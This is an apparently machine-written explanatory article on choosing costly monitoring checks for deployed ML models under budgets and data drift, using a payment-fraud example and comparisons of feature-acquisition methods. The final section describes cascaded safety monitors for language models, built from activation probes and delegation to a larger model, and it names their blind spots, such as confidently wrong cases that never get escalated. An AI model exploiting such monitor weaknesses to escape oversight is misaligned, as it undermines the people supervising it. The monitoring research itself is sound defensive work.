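# Choosing monitoring checks for deployed machine-learning models under a budget and changing data

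## What the checks cost, and why changing data alter the choice

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. Engineers deploy it by connecting it to live data and letting people or other software act on its outputs, such as when a bank approves a payment or a hospital flags a patient. Someone then has to keep watching it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) explains that a deployed system can stay online and return technically valid answers while those answers get worse, without any software error appearing.

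A *check* is any operation that yields information about one input or one output of a deployed model and requires money, waiting time or somebody's attention. Examples include a database lookup, a second model's score, a human review and the purchase of a true label. The *label* is the correct answer for a case, such as "fraudulent" or "genuine" for a payment. A firm with thousands of cases a day cannot run every check on every case, so it needs a *selection policy*, a rule for choosing which checks, if any, to run on a given input.

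Checks against labels are the most informative and often the slowest. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that a bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only after an investigation, a customer's report or a later chargeback (the reversal of a disputed payment). *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay on a real system, where only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) still describes a "blind period" of days or weeks in card fraud.

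A firm may buy a check to decide a particular case, as when an analyst looks at a suspicious payment and stops it. It may also buy an *audit*, which is a check used to estimate the model's error rate. The same analyst can do both jobs. For decisions, the firm sends the payments that look most suspicious, but an audit needs a representative sample of all payments, because fraud is far more common among suspicious payments than among payments overall.

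### A payment firm with three checks

Naveed and colleagues found that only nine of 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool evaluated monitoring in live production. The following example is invented to make the arithmetic easier to see.

Suppose a payment firm's model approves 10,000 payments a day. Of these, 100 are fraudulent, and each fraud that goes through costs the firm 200. The firm can buy three checks:

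- a device lookup at 0.05, which shows whether the customer has used this phone or computer before;
- a second fraud model at 0.20;
- a human review at 5.00, in which the analyst recognises 90% of the frauds that come up.

Only a review can stop a payment. The firm uses scores from the lookup and the second model to choose which payments to review. It may spend an average of 0.25 per payment, or 2,500 a day, and no more than 5.20 on any one payment. The three checks together cost 5.25, so no payment can have all of them.

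If the firm spent everything on reviews of randomly chosen payments, it could afford 500. Those would contain about five frauds, and the analysts would catch 4.5 of them. The cheap checks earn their place by concentrating fraud in the pile that goes to the analysts. Two plans use up the budget exactly:

| | Lookup plan | Second-model plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check on all 10,000 payments | 500 | 2,000 |
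| Human reviews | 400, costing 2,000 | 100, costing 500 |
| Total cost per day | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Frauds among the reviewed payments | 60 | 50 |
| Frauds caught | 54 | 45 |

Half of the payments the second model sends to review are fraudulent, compared with 15% for the lookup. But the second model costs so much that it leaves money for only 100 reviews, so the lookup plan catches nine more frauds a day, worth 1,800.

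The assumed fraud rate of one in a hundred is generous. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at around 0.002% of the total value of transactions in 2024, or €4.2 billion. That rate measures value rather than the number of payments, but one in a hundred is clearly far above it. The assumed analyst catch rate is also generous. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes that an analyst refuses a fraudulent payment with a probability between 0.50 and 0.85, depending on the type of fraud, and notes that these values have not been calibrated. A lower catch rate would reduce both plans' results in proportion without changing their ranking.

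The example leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing genuine payments, which a real firm would have to count. *PixSim* assumes that analysts refuse 3% of the genuine payments they review. They would therefore refuse about ten a day under the lookup plan, where they review 340, and between one and two under the second-model plan. If each wrong refusal cost the firm more than about 207, the second-model plan would be the better choice.

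### Forms of budget

The payment firm must stay within two per-instance budgets, which limit spending per input. The 5.20 is a *hard cap*, which no single input may exceed. The 0.25 is an *average budget*, so the firm may spend much more on some payments if it spends less on others. A *fixed total* instead limits spending over a period, however many inputs arrive. On a day with 10,000 payments, an average of 0.25 and a total of 2,500 allow the same spending. If 12,000 payments arrive, the average budget allows 3,000, while the fixed total still allows only 2,500, or about 0.21 per payment.

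A firm usually has a fixed number of analyst hours, because it cannot hire analysts by the hour as alerts come in. *PixSim* models this with a baseline team of six analysts and a queue in which alerts expire if nobody reaches them in time. The assumed time per case has a median of six minutes and a mean of about 7.2, so the lookup plan's 400 reviews would take about 48 hours, a full eight-hour day for all six analysts. The second-model plan needs 12 hours. A firm with two analysts could not run the lookup plan, whatever its budget.

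*Active feature acquisition* means choosing which missing feature values to acquire for an input, given their costs. (A feature is one recorded property of an input, such as a blood pressure or a device's age.) *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) contrasts the hard budget with a "soft" one, which sets no limit but adds a penalty for each unit of cost. The policy acquires whatever is worth the penalty, so difficult cases receive more. A hard cap is easier to interpret, because few people have an intuition for the right penalty. *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, calls the cap more natural where resources are strictly limited for each case. For example, a patient can bear only so many tests, even if the next one is inexpensive. But under a cap, some cases go without the tests that would have settled them.

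A budget that limits the average cost per case allows results at least as good as a cap of the same size on every case. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Chehreghani, 2026) shows that, at equal average cost, the best soft-budget policy has an expected loss no greater than that of the best hard-budget policy. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) shows that, for a budget of a given size, the best value under a cap on every case is at most the best value under a cap on the expected cost. In the payments example, which is an extreme case, a hard cap of 0.25 would let the firm buy the lookup and the second model for every payment but never a review, so it could spend 2,500 a day and stop no fraud. With 0.25 as an average, it catches 54 frauds.

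This also matters when reading published comparisons. Aronsson and Chehreghani warn that a soft-budget method may look better than a hard-budget one only because it spent more than the hard-budget method's cap on the difficult cases.

### Kinds of drift

Both plans depend on how many frauds each cheap check places at the top of its ranking, and that number changes over time. Payments arrive one after another, as a *stream*, and each check must be bought when the payment arrives or not at all. *Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, the labels, or the relation between them. In symbols, if $P_t(X,Y)$ is the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ at time $t$, drift has occurred between times $t$ and $u$ when $P_t(X,Y) \neq P_u(X,Y)$.

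The inputs may change on their own. For example, more customers buy from foreign shops in December than in June, but a given kind of foreign purchase is no more likely to be fraudulent. In this case, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same.

The class proportions may change. For example, a gang might double its activity, so the firm sees 200 frauds a day instead of 100, all of them similar to the old ones.

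The relation between input and label may change, which many writers call concept drift. For example, payments to newly added payees may be mostly harmless until a telephone scam spreads in which victims send money to new payees themselves. The same payment details then point to fraud.

*Feature drift* occurs when some features become, or stop being, relevant to the prediction task (Barddal, Gomes and colleagues, 2017, *A survey on feature drift adaptation*). Dadzie and Porwik use the term in a similar sense in *Detecting Feature Drift by Monitoring Feature-Rank Stability in Data Streams*, where they rank features by relevance and monitor whether the ranking holds. They are right not to equate feature drift with concept drift. If every customer, honest or not, began to pay from a familiar device, the lookup would return the same answer for everyone and be useless, even if the risk attached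 to that answer had not changed. Leest and colleagues and Naveed and colleagues, however, use "feature drift" to mean a change in the distribution of the inputs.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that these kinds of change overlap. They also differ in how much they cost to detect. The firm can detect a change in the inputs from data it already has, but it typically needs labels to detect a change in the relation between input and label.

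A visible change in the inputs also doesn't show what caused it. Leest and colleagues describe a music service whose activity figures fall. Users may be listening less and about to cancel, or a failed join between two tables may have filled the field with zeros. They estimated the model's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) without new labels, by reweighting old labelled cases to resemble current ones. The estimate was off by 0.01 on average when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. If a lookup suddenly looks useless, the payment firm may need a new plan or only a repair.

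### Harmful and benign drift

Much drift does no damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed that a warning should depend on the damage. Let $R_S$ be the model's expected loss on the data it started with and $R_T$ its expected loss now. Drift is *harmful* if

$$R_T > R_S + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the operator fixes in advance, and *benign* otherwise. In one of their illustrations the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, a very large change, but the two classes lie so far apart that a model which separated them before still does. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) retains the idea and treats an excessive rise above the nominal loss as the sign of harm. Finding out whether the limit has been passed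 takes audits, which have a budget problem of their own.

The verdict depends on the measure of error. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that a shift in class proportions changes accuracy, precision and F1 even when the classifier is no better or worse, so a detector can raise an alarm on the shift alone. For example, the lookup with a fixed threshold flags 60 of 100 frauds and 340 genuine payments, so its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 15%. If fraud doubles to 200 of the 10,000 payments and nothing else changes, precision rises to about 26% even though the lookup has not improved.

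Now suppose fraudsters learn to work from their victims' own devices. There are still 100 frauds a day, but the lookup's top 400 payments contain only 25 of them. The lookup plan now catches 22.5 frauds, while the second-model plan still catches 45 if its scores do not depend on the device. The second-model plan is now the better one, and a firm that keeps the lookup plan loses 4,500 a day compared with switching. The two plans would be equal if the lookup's 400 payments contained 50 frauds, one sixth fewer than the original 60.

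After this reversal, the lookup plan still brings in more than it costs, since 22.5 frauds are worth 4,500 and the plan costs 2,500. A manager who looked only at that comparison would see no reason to change plans. The deployed model is also no worse. It lets 100 frauds through, as it did before the drift, so the drift is benign by the definition above and an audit of the model's error rate would find no problem. A firm therefore has to track the usefulness of its checks separately from the accuracy of its model.

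### The problem in symbols

Let $S$ be the set of checks that a selection policy $\pi$ buys for an input $x$ with label $y$. The policy may look at the result of one check before it chooses the next. Write $c(S)$ for the cost of the checks and $v(S,x,y)$ for the benefit, which in the example is 200 if a review stops a fraud and zero otherwise. With an average budget $b$ and a hard cap $B$, the task at time $t$ is

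$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_t[v(S,x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_t[c(S)] \le b \quad \text{and} \quad c(S) \le B \text{ for every input.}$$

The payment firm has $b = 0.25$ and $B = 5.20$. The lookup plan has an expected benefit per payment of 1.08 before the drift and 0.45 after it. The second-model plan has an expected benefit of 0.90 per payment throughout. Neither plan is necessarily the best policy. For instance, a firm could run the lookup on every payment and the second model only on the doubtful ones.

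The subscript $t$ represents drift. The best policy can change even if the prices and limits stay the same, because the expected benefit and expected cost are both averages over the current data. Most methods for active feature acquisition do not allow for this. According to Aronsson and colleagues, they learn from fully observed examples and assume that live cases come from the same distribution. Most also handle only one of the two limits. Aronsson and Chehreghani define an objective with both a price on cost and a cap, and observe that existing methods use one or the other.

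The firm can replace the constraint on average cost with a charge $\lambda$ for every unit spent, so that the policy maximises $\mathbb{E}_t[v - \lambda c]$ under the hard cap. Bingham identifies $\lambda$ as the Lagrange multiplier of the expected-cost problem, which is roughly the extra benefit that one more unit of average budget would buy. Bingham ties this multiplier to the average budget, not to the hard cap. With the charge set, the firm can consider each payment separately instead of planning for all 10,000 together, and run a check only if it is worth more than $\lambda$ times its cost. But the right $\lambda$ depends on the data. If a wave of suspicious payments arrives and the firm leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, more reviews will pass this test and spending will exceed the budget.

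## Choosing which checks to run on one input

A check is worth the loss that its result lets the firm avoid. Suppose the firm holds evidence $e$ about a payment and can take one of several actions $a$, each with a loss $L(a,y)$ that depends on the true label $y$. Without another check, it can only take the action with the lowest expected loss. With check $i$, it sees a result $r$ first and may then act differently. The value of the check is the difference:

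$$\text{value}(i \mid e) = \min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,y)\mid e] - \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,y)\mid e, r]\Big].$$

In the payments example, a payment with fraud probability $p$ costs the firm $200p$ on average if nobody reviews it. Analysts recognise 90% of frauds, so a review cuts the expected loss by $180p$, to $20p$. A review costs 5, so it pays for itself when $p$ is above 5/180, or about 2.8%. If analysts also refuse 3% of genuine payments, at a cost to the firm of 20 each, the threshold rises to 3.1%.

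### The price of the budget

The firm may not be able to afford to review every payment with a fraud probability above 2.8%. Its best option is then to rank payments by that probability and review from the top until the money runs out. Suppose the money runs out at a probability of 10%. The last review costs 5 and saves 18 on average, so the last unit of money spent saves 3.6. This value is the multiplier $\lambda$ on the budget.

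At this price, a review must save at least 18, the second model at least 0.72 and the lookup at least 0.18. A firm with plenty of money would use $\lambda = 1$ and review everything above 2.8%. A firm can find $\lambda$ by trying several values on past payments and keeping the one at which average spending meets the budget.

The lookup's value comes entirely from changing which payments the firm reviews. In the original example it flags 60% of frauds and about 3.4% of genuine payments. Suppose these rates hold whatever the payment's fraud probability was before the lookup. With reviews reserved for payments above 10%, three payments come out as follows:

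| Fraud probability before the lookup | After a flag | After no flag | Does the firm review? | Value of the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.04% | Never | 0 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.4% | Only after a flag | 0.36 |
| 50% | 95% | 29% | Always | 0 |

For the payment at 1%, the lookup raises a flag 4% of the time. Reviewing the payment after a flag is worth 27 and costs 18, a gain of 9. The lookup's expected gain is therefore 4% of 9, or 0.36, which is twice its cost. For the other two payments, the lookup changes the firm's estimate but not what it does, so the firm should not buy it. Under these assumptions, the lookup is worth its cost only for payments between about 0.8% and 21%.

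### The order of checks that can each settle the case

Sometimes any one of several checks can settle a case, and the firm only has to decide which to run first. Suppose the lookup costs 0.05 and clears 10% of payments, while the second model costs 0.20 and clears 50%. The firm stops as soon as one of them clears the payment. If the lookup goes first, the firm always pays 0.05 and pays another 0.20 in the remaining 90% of cases, for an expected cost of 0.230. If the second model goes first, the expected cost is 0.20 plus half of 0.05, or 0.225. The more expensive check should therefore go first, which saves 50 over 10,000 payments, enough to pay for ten reviews.

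The general rule is to run the checks in increasing order of cost divided by the probability of stopping. Here the ratios are 0.5 for the lookup and 0.4 for the second model. To see why, take two neighbouring checks with costs $c_1, c_2$ and stopping probabilities $s_1, s_2$. Running check 1 first is cheaper when

$$c_1 + (1-s_1)c_2 < c_2 + (1-s_2)c_1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{c_1}{s_1} < \frac{c_2}{s_2}.$$

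Swapping neighbours that are out of order therefore always lowers the cost, until the list is sorted. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of the field, gives this order as optimal whether testing stops at the first failure or at the first pass. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) lists other names for the problem, including pipelined filter ordering and satisficing search. A sorted list is far easier to run than a decision tree whose size grows exponentially with the number of tests, which the paper notes can be the best strategy for more general testing problems.

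The proof assumes that the checks are independent. With two checks, correlation makes no difference, because the expected cost depends only on how often the first one settles the case. With three, correlation can change the best order. For example, the third check could be a text message that asks the customer to confirm the payment. It costs 0.30 and settles half of all cases, independently of the other checks. Its ratio is 0.6, so the rule puts it last, and the sequence of second model, lookup and message costs 0.36 on average.

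Now suppose that the lookup clears only payments that the second model would also have cleared. Its overall stopping probability is still 10%, so the rule gives the same order as before. But the lookup cannot clear a payment that the second model has failed to clear, so the sequence costs 0.375. Moving the lookup to the end reduces the cost to 0.3625, and dropping the lookup reduces it to 0.35.

The remedy is to use the probability that a check will settle the case *given the earlier results*. Once the second model has run, the lookup has no chance of settling the case, so it drops out. Recomputing the ratios after every result is usually sensible but no longer guarantees the lowest cost.

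### Buying features one at a time

Many checks return a value, such as a device's age, that shifts the probabilities but doesn't settle the case, so the firm decides after running several. Active feature acquisition addresses this situation by treating each check as spending part of the budget to obtain one feature.

The model that makes the final prediction can use only the features the policy has acquired. Engineers commonly handle missing features by masking. They replace each missing value with a placeholder, such as zero, and add a list of ones and zeros that marks which values are real. They train the model on complete past records with some features hidden. The methods below also need complete past records, and feature drift can make what they learn from those records outdated.

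Aronsson and colleagues write the best achievable result as a recursion. In terms of loss, if the policy may make at most $k$ more purchases, then

$$V_k(e) = \min\Big\{\underbrace{\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,y)\mid e]}_{\text{stop now}},\ \min_i \big(\lambda c_i + \mathbb{E}_r[V_{k-1}(e,r)]\big)\Big\}.$$

The policy compares stopping now with running each possible check and then continuing in the best way. Solving this exactly is practical only for small problems. With 20 features of two values each, there are $3^{20}$, or nearly 3.5 billion, states of knowledge, because each feature can be unknown or have either value. Aronsson and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is intractable in general, even when every probability is known. The methods in use approximate the recursion in different ways.

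### Greedy selection

A greedy policy, which the literature also calls myopic, looks only one purchase ahead. The usual version works with information:

1. Measure the uncertainty about the label, given the features bought so far. The standard measure is entropy $H$, which is 0 bits when the label is certain and 1 bit when two labels are equally likely.
2. For each remaining feature, list the values it might take and how likely they are, and compute the entropy that would remain after each one. The expected drop is the *information gain*, written $I(y; x_i \mid e)$.
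3. Divide each gain by the feature's cost and buy the feature with the highest ratio.
4. Repeat with the new value included, until the budget runs out or no gain is worth its cost.

For an average payment, with a fraud probability of 1%, the entropy is 0.081 bits. The lookup lowers it by 0.019 bits on average and the second model by 0.025. But the lookup costs a quarter as much, so it lowers entropy by 0.38 bits per unit of money, compared with 0.13 for the second model. The greedy policy therefore runs the lookup first.

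Information gain is only a proxy for value. For the payment at 50% in the table above, the lookup lowers the entropy by about 0.31 bits, about 16 times as much as for the payment at 1%. But that lookup is worth nothing, because the firm will review the payment anyway. A firm that knows its losses in money should use them directly in the recursion.

Estimating the gain is the hard part in practice. Generative methods such as EDDI model the missing features, sample likely values and see how much each would change the prediction. Discriminative methods skip this step. DIME, for example, trains a network on past records to predict how much the loss will fall when a given feature is added. Aronsson and colleagues explain that the network's output equals the information gain if the underlying predictor is perfect. They consider generative models harder to train because they must cover every combination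 of features, including those no policy would select. However, *AFABench* found EDDI not much worse than the discriminative methods, so the difference may matter less than earlier work suggested.

The greedy policy achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best policy's utility if features show diminishing returns, meaning that a feature never adds more on average after other purchases than before them, and if no feature does harm on average. According to Aronsson and colleagues, entropy does not meet these conditions, even if the features are independent given the label. An alternative objective, EC², does meet them. It is based on pairs of cases that fit the evidence but belong to different classes, and the greedy policy buys the feature expected to separate the most pairs per unit of cost. The guarantee then applies to separating pairs, which is related to reducing prediction loss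 but not the same.

### Where greedy selection fails

In one example, half of a group of payments are made with cards from country A and half with cards from country B. In 95% of the payments, the billing address is in the same country as the card, and the payment is genuine. In the other 5%, split evenly between the two countries, the billing address is in a different country from the card, and the payment is fraudulent.

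The fraud probability stays at 5% whether the card is from A or B, and knowing only the billing country doesn't change it either. Together, the two show whether the payment is fraudulent. Suppose each costs 0.05 to look up and the price of money is still 3.6. Without them, the firm would not review any of these payments, because a review would save 9 on average against a charge of 18. With both, it reviews only the 5% of payments where the countries don't match. Each of those reviews saves 180, or 162 after the charge, so the pair is worth 5% of 162, or 8.10, against a charge of 0.36 for looking them up.

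A greedy policy computes a gain of zero for each country alone and buys neither. If budget remains and a third feature has even a small gain, the policy buys that feature instead. Two steps of lookahead would be enough to find the pair. If a firm already knows about the pair, it is simpler to add "do the countries match?" as a single check at a cost of 0.10.

Bundling is harder when a check is useful because it shows which check to run next. *AFABench* includes an artificial dataset, CUBE-NM, built around this problem. Each case belongs to one of eight classes and has a context feature and several blocks of ten features. Only one block carries information about the class, and the context feature shows which. The context is unrelated to the class, so its information gain is zero. *AFABench* proves that, with no noise, equal costs and $n$ blocks, the greedy policy must acquire an average of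 $13(2n+1)/16$ features to identify the class with certainty. The best policy needs an average of 3.25 for two or more blocks, while the greedy policy needs 5.69 with three blocks and 8.94 with five. With a single block, the context isn't needed, and the greedy policy is nearly optimal, averaging 2.44 features against 2.25.

### Learning from whole sequences of purchases

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on complete sequences. A program hides the features of a past record and lets the policy reveal them one by one. Revealing a feature adds a penalty of $\lambda c_i$, and stopping adds a penalty equal to the prediction's loss. Training makes sequences with a low total penalty more likely. In the country example, a sequence that happens to include both countries ends with a much smaller penalty, so the policy can learn to reveal both even though neither helps alone.

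Training is noisy, especially with many features, because the penalty for a bad prediction comes only at the end and many earlier feature acquisitions may have contributed to it. Some designers add a small reward for the information gained at each step, which makes training more stable but also moves the policy back towards greedy behaviour.

*AFABench* shows that results from reinforcement-learning methods can be unreliable. On CUBE-NM with five blocks, one such method, OL, regularly acquired the context feature, though not always first, and did best at small budgets. Another, JAFA, never acquired it and performed worse. JAFA also took the most computing time of all the methods tested.

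### Planning with sets of features

Another approach is to evaluate sets of features, which can identify features that are useful together. AACO (approximate acquisition-conditioned oracle) finds the training records that most resemble the current case on the features already acquired. It then draws many random sets of the remaining features, uses those records to estimate the loss after acquiring each set, and adds the set's cost. If acquiring nothing gives the lowest total, the policy stops. Otherwise, it acquires one feature from the best set and repeats the process with the new value.

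This would find the country pair, but it undervalues context features. It treats each set of checks as fixed, whereas a real policy can choose the next check after seeing each result. A context feature is useful because it helps determine which checks to run next. *AFABench* reports that AACO will never select the context feature first on CUBE-NM, although it still beat the greedy methods there. AACO is also slow, because it repeats the search at every step of every case.

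Huang, Dinh and Oliva (2025), in *Information Templates*, do most of the searching in advance. They build a small library of feature sets, called templates, so that every past case has at least one template that predicts it well at low cost. Starting from random sets, the search picks the one with the lowest average loss plus cost, then repeatedly adds the one that most improves the library. The next round selects again from the chosen templates, versions of them with features randomly dropped, and some new random sets. A further training stage adjusts the templates to suit the policy that will use them.

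For a new case, the policy estimates how well each template would do given what it has seen so far, and weighs that against the cost of the template's missing features. It acquires the lowest-cost missing feature from the best template, then evaluates the templates again. Huang and colleagues prove that adding templates to the library brings diminishing returns, a property under which greedy selection works well. But greedy selection from all possible sets would take too long, so the search covers only a sample of them.

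The library also makes the policy easier to inspect. Huang and colleagues turn the policy into decision trees that show which features it selects and when. On an artificial dataset with 20 features, five feature sets accounted for 99.9% of cases. A payment firm could use a list of such sets to explain to an auditor why one customer's payment got a device lookup and another's did not.

### Sending the gradient through the purchases

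Aronsson and Chehreghani keep the aim of reinforcement learning but change how the policy learns. Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. Gradients can't pass through the decision to acquire a feature, because the policy either acquires it or does not. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem by trying many sequences and comparing the outcomes, which causes much of the noise.

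Their method, NM-PPG, uses training records that already contain every feature value, so it doesn't need to simulate the world and only has to make the acquisition of features smooth. During training, it represents each choice as a set of fractions, so a step may be 80% an acquisition of one feature and 20% of another. It treats stopping the same way, by tracking the share of each sequence that has not yet stopped. The final loss then varies smoothly with the policy's parameters, so training can propagate the gradient back through the whole sequence to the first acquisition.

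In practice, a policy cannot acquire 80% of a feature, so the program uses whole features to calculate the loss and fractions only to calculate the gradient, which makes the gradient slightly biased. Lowering a temperature setting moves the fractions closer to zero or one. Aronsson and Chehreghani lower it from 0.8 to 0.02 in five stages. They start high because their analysis shows that fractions near zero or one make the gradient unstable while the policy does not yet clearly favor one feature over another.

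### What the comparisons found

*AFABench* compares greedy, reinforcement-learning and set-based methods with static selection, which selects the same features for every case. It uses artificial data and real data from medicine, marketing, physics and images. In its main results, all methods share one predictor so that differences come from the choice of features. It averages results over five splits of the data.

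Under a soft budget, greedy methods were often among the best. AACO did clearly better on a few datasets, including CUBE-NM and a set of HIV trial data, and the reinforcement-learning methods generally did not match it. Under a hard budget, looking ahead helped less, and static selection ranked among the best on three datasets: diabetes diagnosis, deaths in intensive care and bank marketing.

Most of these experiments gave every feature the same cost, which is a serious limitation for a firm whose checks cost from 0.05 to 5.00. *AFABench* included one test with unequal costs, in which ten features each had an equally informative copy at twice the price, so a sensible policy would never buy the copies. Of the four methods whose purchases *AFABench* plots for this test, only OL consistently avoided the copies at every budget. AACO uses cost to rank sets of features, but not to pick a feature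 from the winning set.

Huang and colleagues compared templates with AACO, DIME, static selection and another set-based method called SEFA on one artificial and five real datasets. On most of the datasets, templates reached higher accuracy with fewer features, and they usually ran faster. Huang and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, saying that earlier papers had found the methods they did include to be at least as good. All features had the same cost here too, so the rule of acquiring the lowest-cost missing feature in a template had no effect.

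Aronsson and Chehreghani compared NM-PPG with seven other methods on four artificial and eight real datasets, using five random seeds. The table gives the average area under the performance-cost curve for six of the eight methods, where higher is better. GDFS is a greedy method that trains its policy on the loss after acquiring one more feature, and GSMRL is a reinforcement-learning method that also models the missing features.

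| Method | Approach | Soft budget, artificial data | Soft budget, real data | Hard budget, artificial data | Hard budget, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NM-PPG | Gradient through all purchases | 0.894 | 0.705 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| GSMRL | Reinforcement learning | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.664 | 0.674 |
| OL | Reinforcement learning | 0.876 | 0.623 | 0.597 | 0.594 |
| GDFS | Greedy | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.480 | 0.686 |
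| DIME | Greedy | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.453 | 0.671 |
| AACO | Sets of features | 0.657 | 0.628 | 0.443 | 0.629 |

The greedy methods perform much worse on the artificial datasets, which all contain features whose benefit appears only later. On real data the gap nearly closes, with NM-PPG leading GDFS by 0.023 under a soft budget and 0.003 under a hard one. Part of the soft-budget lead may come from better stopping rather than better feature choices, since stopping plays no part under a hard budget. NM-PPG learns its stopping rule, whereas GDFS has none of its own, so Aronsson and Chehreghani gave it a simple threshold on uncertainty.

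Choosing well when to stop can reduce the number of checks needed. On Connect4, where the task is to predict the result of a board game from some of its 42 squares, NM-PPG reached 83.2% accuracy under a soft budget after observing an average of 9.3 squares. With a hard budget of 12 squares for every case, it reached 80.1%.

Looking ahead helped on some real data. NM-PPG outperformed the greedy methods on two medical datasets, one on mortality and one on breast cancer. On both, it learned to take screening measurements that predicted nothing by themselves but indicated which laboratory tests to order next. On diabetes data, it learned a similar routine but was only competitive.

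Results for some methods differ between the comparisons. AACO was among the strongest under *AFABench*'s soft budget but had the lowest overall score in Aronsson and Chehreghani's soft-budget test, even though both used versions of CUBE-NM. *AFABench*'s unfavorable results for reinforcement learning do not cover GSMRL, which it did not test and which came second overall in the later study. GSMRL did relatively worse when there were many features. On handwritten digits with 784 pixels to choose from, it scored 0.652, compared with 0.707 for NM-PPG and 0.389 for OL. The two studies are also not independent, since Aronsson and Chehreghani co-wrote *AFABench*. A firm should therefore test candidate methods on its own records before relying on any published ranking.

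### When the simpler method suffices

A firm with only a few checks doesn't need the learned policies. The payment firm has three checks. If each returns one of two results, then at any point each check is either not yet run or has given one of those results, so there are at most 27 states of knowledge and a short program can solve the recursion exactly. The firm needs enough past cases to estimate the probabilities in each state, but it can then choose checks using its real costs and losses instead of information gain.

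With more checks, static selection is the natural method to try first. It takes little compute to train and is easy to explain, and on some of *AFABench*'s datasets no other method clearly beat it. Choosing features separately for each case adds little if the same few are useful for nearly all cases.

Greedy selection is the next method to try when different cases need different features. It trains much faster than methods that look ahead and performs about as well on many real datasets. Its known weakness is fairly easy to check for. A firm can test on past records whether pairs of features predict much better together than separately, and bundle the pairs that do. It can also ask its analysts whether they use some result mainly to decide what to look at next.

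If they do, a method that looks ahead may be worth the extra training and the risk that the training fails. The case is strongest when a cheap screening check determines which of several expensive checks is relevant, as in the medical examples. *AFABench* leaves to future work how to predict whether looking ahead will be worthwhile on a given dataset. Until that is known, a firm can test this by running a greedy policy and a non-greedy one on the same held-out records at the same average cost. If a firm has just one cheap check and one expensive one, it needs only a rule for which cases to send to the expensive check.

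## Passing cases from a cheap check to an expensive one

A firm can combine a cheap check and an expensive one in a *cascade*. The cheap check runs on every input, and the expensive one runs only on the cases that the cheap check passes to it. The payment firm's lookup plan is a cascade because the lookup scores all 10,000 payments and sends 400 to analysts.

At present, cascades are mainly used to monitor large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for unsafe conversations. Having a second language model of the same size read every conversation would roughly double the running cost. An *activation probe* costs far less. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The language model computes its activations anyway,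 so the probe adds only its own arithmetic.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to flag conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models on the same task, with about a millionth of the computation. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. A 43% detection rate is too low for a monitor that blocks users on its own. In a cascade, a false alarm from the probe only triggers a call to the larger model, so the company can tolerate many more false alarms.

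### Routing by uncertainty

McKenzie and colleagues send the larger model the cases on which the probe is least certain:

1. Score every conversation in a batch with the probe.
2. Find the median score and select the k% of conversations that rank closest to it. In a batch of 1,000 with k at 10, these are the 100 in the middle of the ranking.
3. Run the larger model on the selected conversations.
4. Average the two scores for those conversations, and keep the probe's score for the rest.

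Uncertainty was measured by distance from the median score, rather than from the more obvious 0.5, because the probe's scores were poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.9 did not correspond to a 90% chance of high stakes.

The cascade did better than either of its parts alone for every larger model shown except the strongest, Llama-3.3-70B. Averaging the probe's score with a small language model's score improved the result even though the language model was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. Sending 40% of the cases to one mid-sized model worked as well as using that model alone on all of them.

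Sending the larger model the cases whose probe scores are nearest the median has two faults. First, it needs a batch, because the median isn't known until all the scores are in, and a payment firm can't hold a payment until the end of the day to see how it ranks. Second, it selects cases by the probe's uncertainty, which is a poor measure of whether the larger model would help. If neither model can classify a difficult case, calling the larger one gains nothing, and if the probe is confident but wrong, the case never goes to the larger model.

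### Delegation value

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, try to correct both faults. They use the name *expert* for the expensive model and define the *delegation value* of a case $x$ with correct label $y$ as

$$\text{DV}(x,y) = P_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x),$$

which is how much more probability the expert gives to the correct label than the probe does.

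Suppose the probe gives a conversation a 0.30 probability of being unsafe and the expert gives it 0.90. If the conversation is unsafe, the delegation value is 0.90 − 0.30 = +0.60. If it is safe, the probe gave the correct label 0.70 and the expert gave it 0.10, so the delegation value is −0.60 and calling the expert makes the result worse. If both models give 0.50, the delegation value is zero, even though the probe is as uncertain as it can be.

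Delegation value, like information gain, doesn't account for money. A gain of 0.60 counts the same for a fraud that would cost 200 as for a genuine payment where a mistake would cost 20, so a firm that knows its losses could measure the money saved instead.

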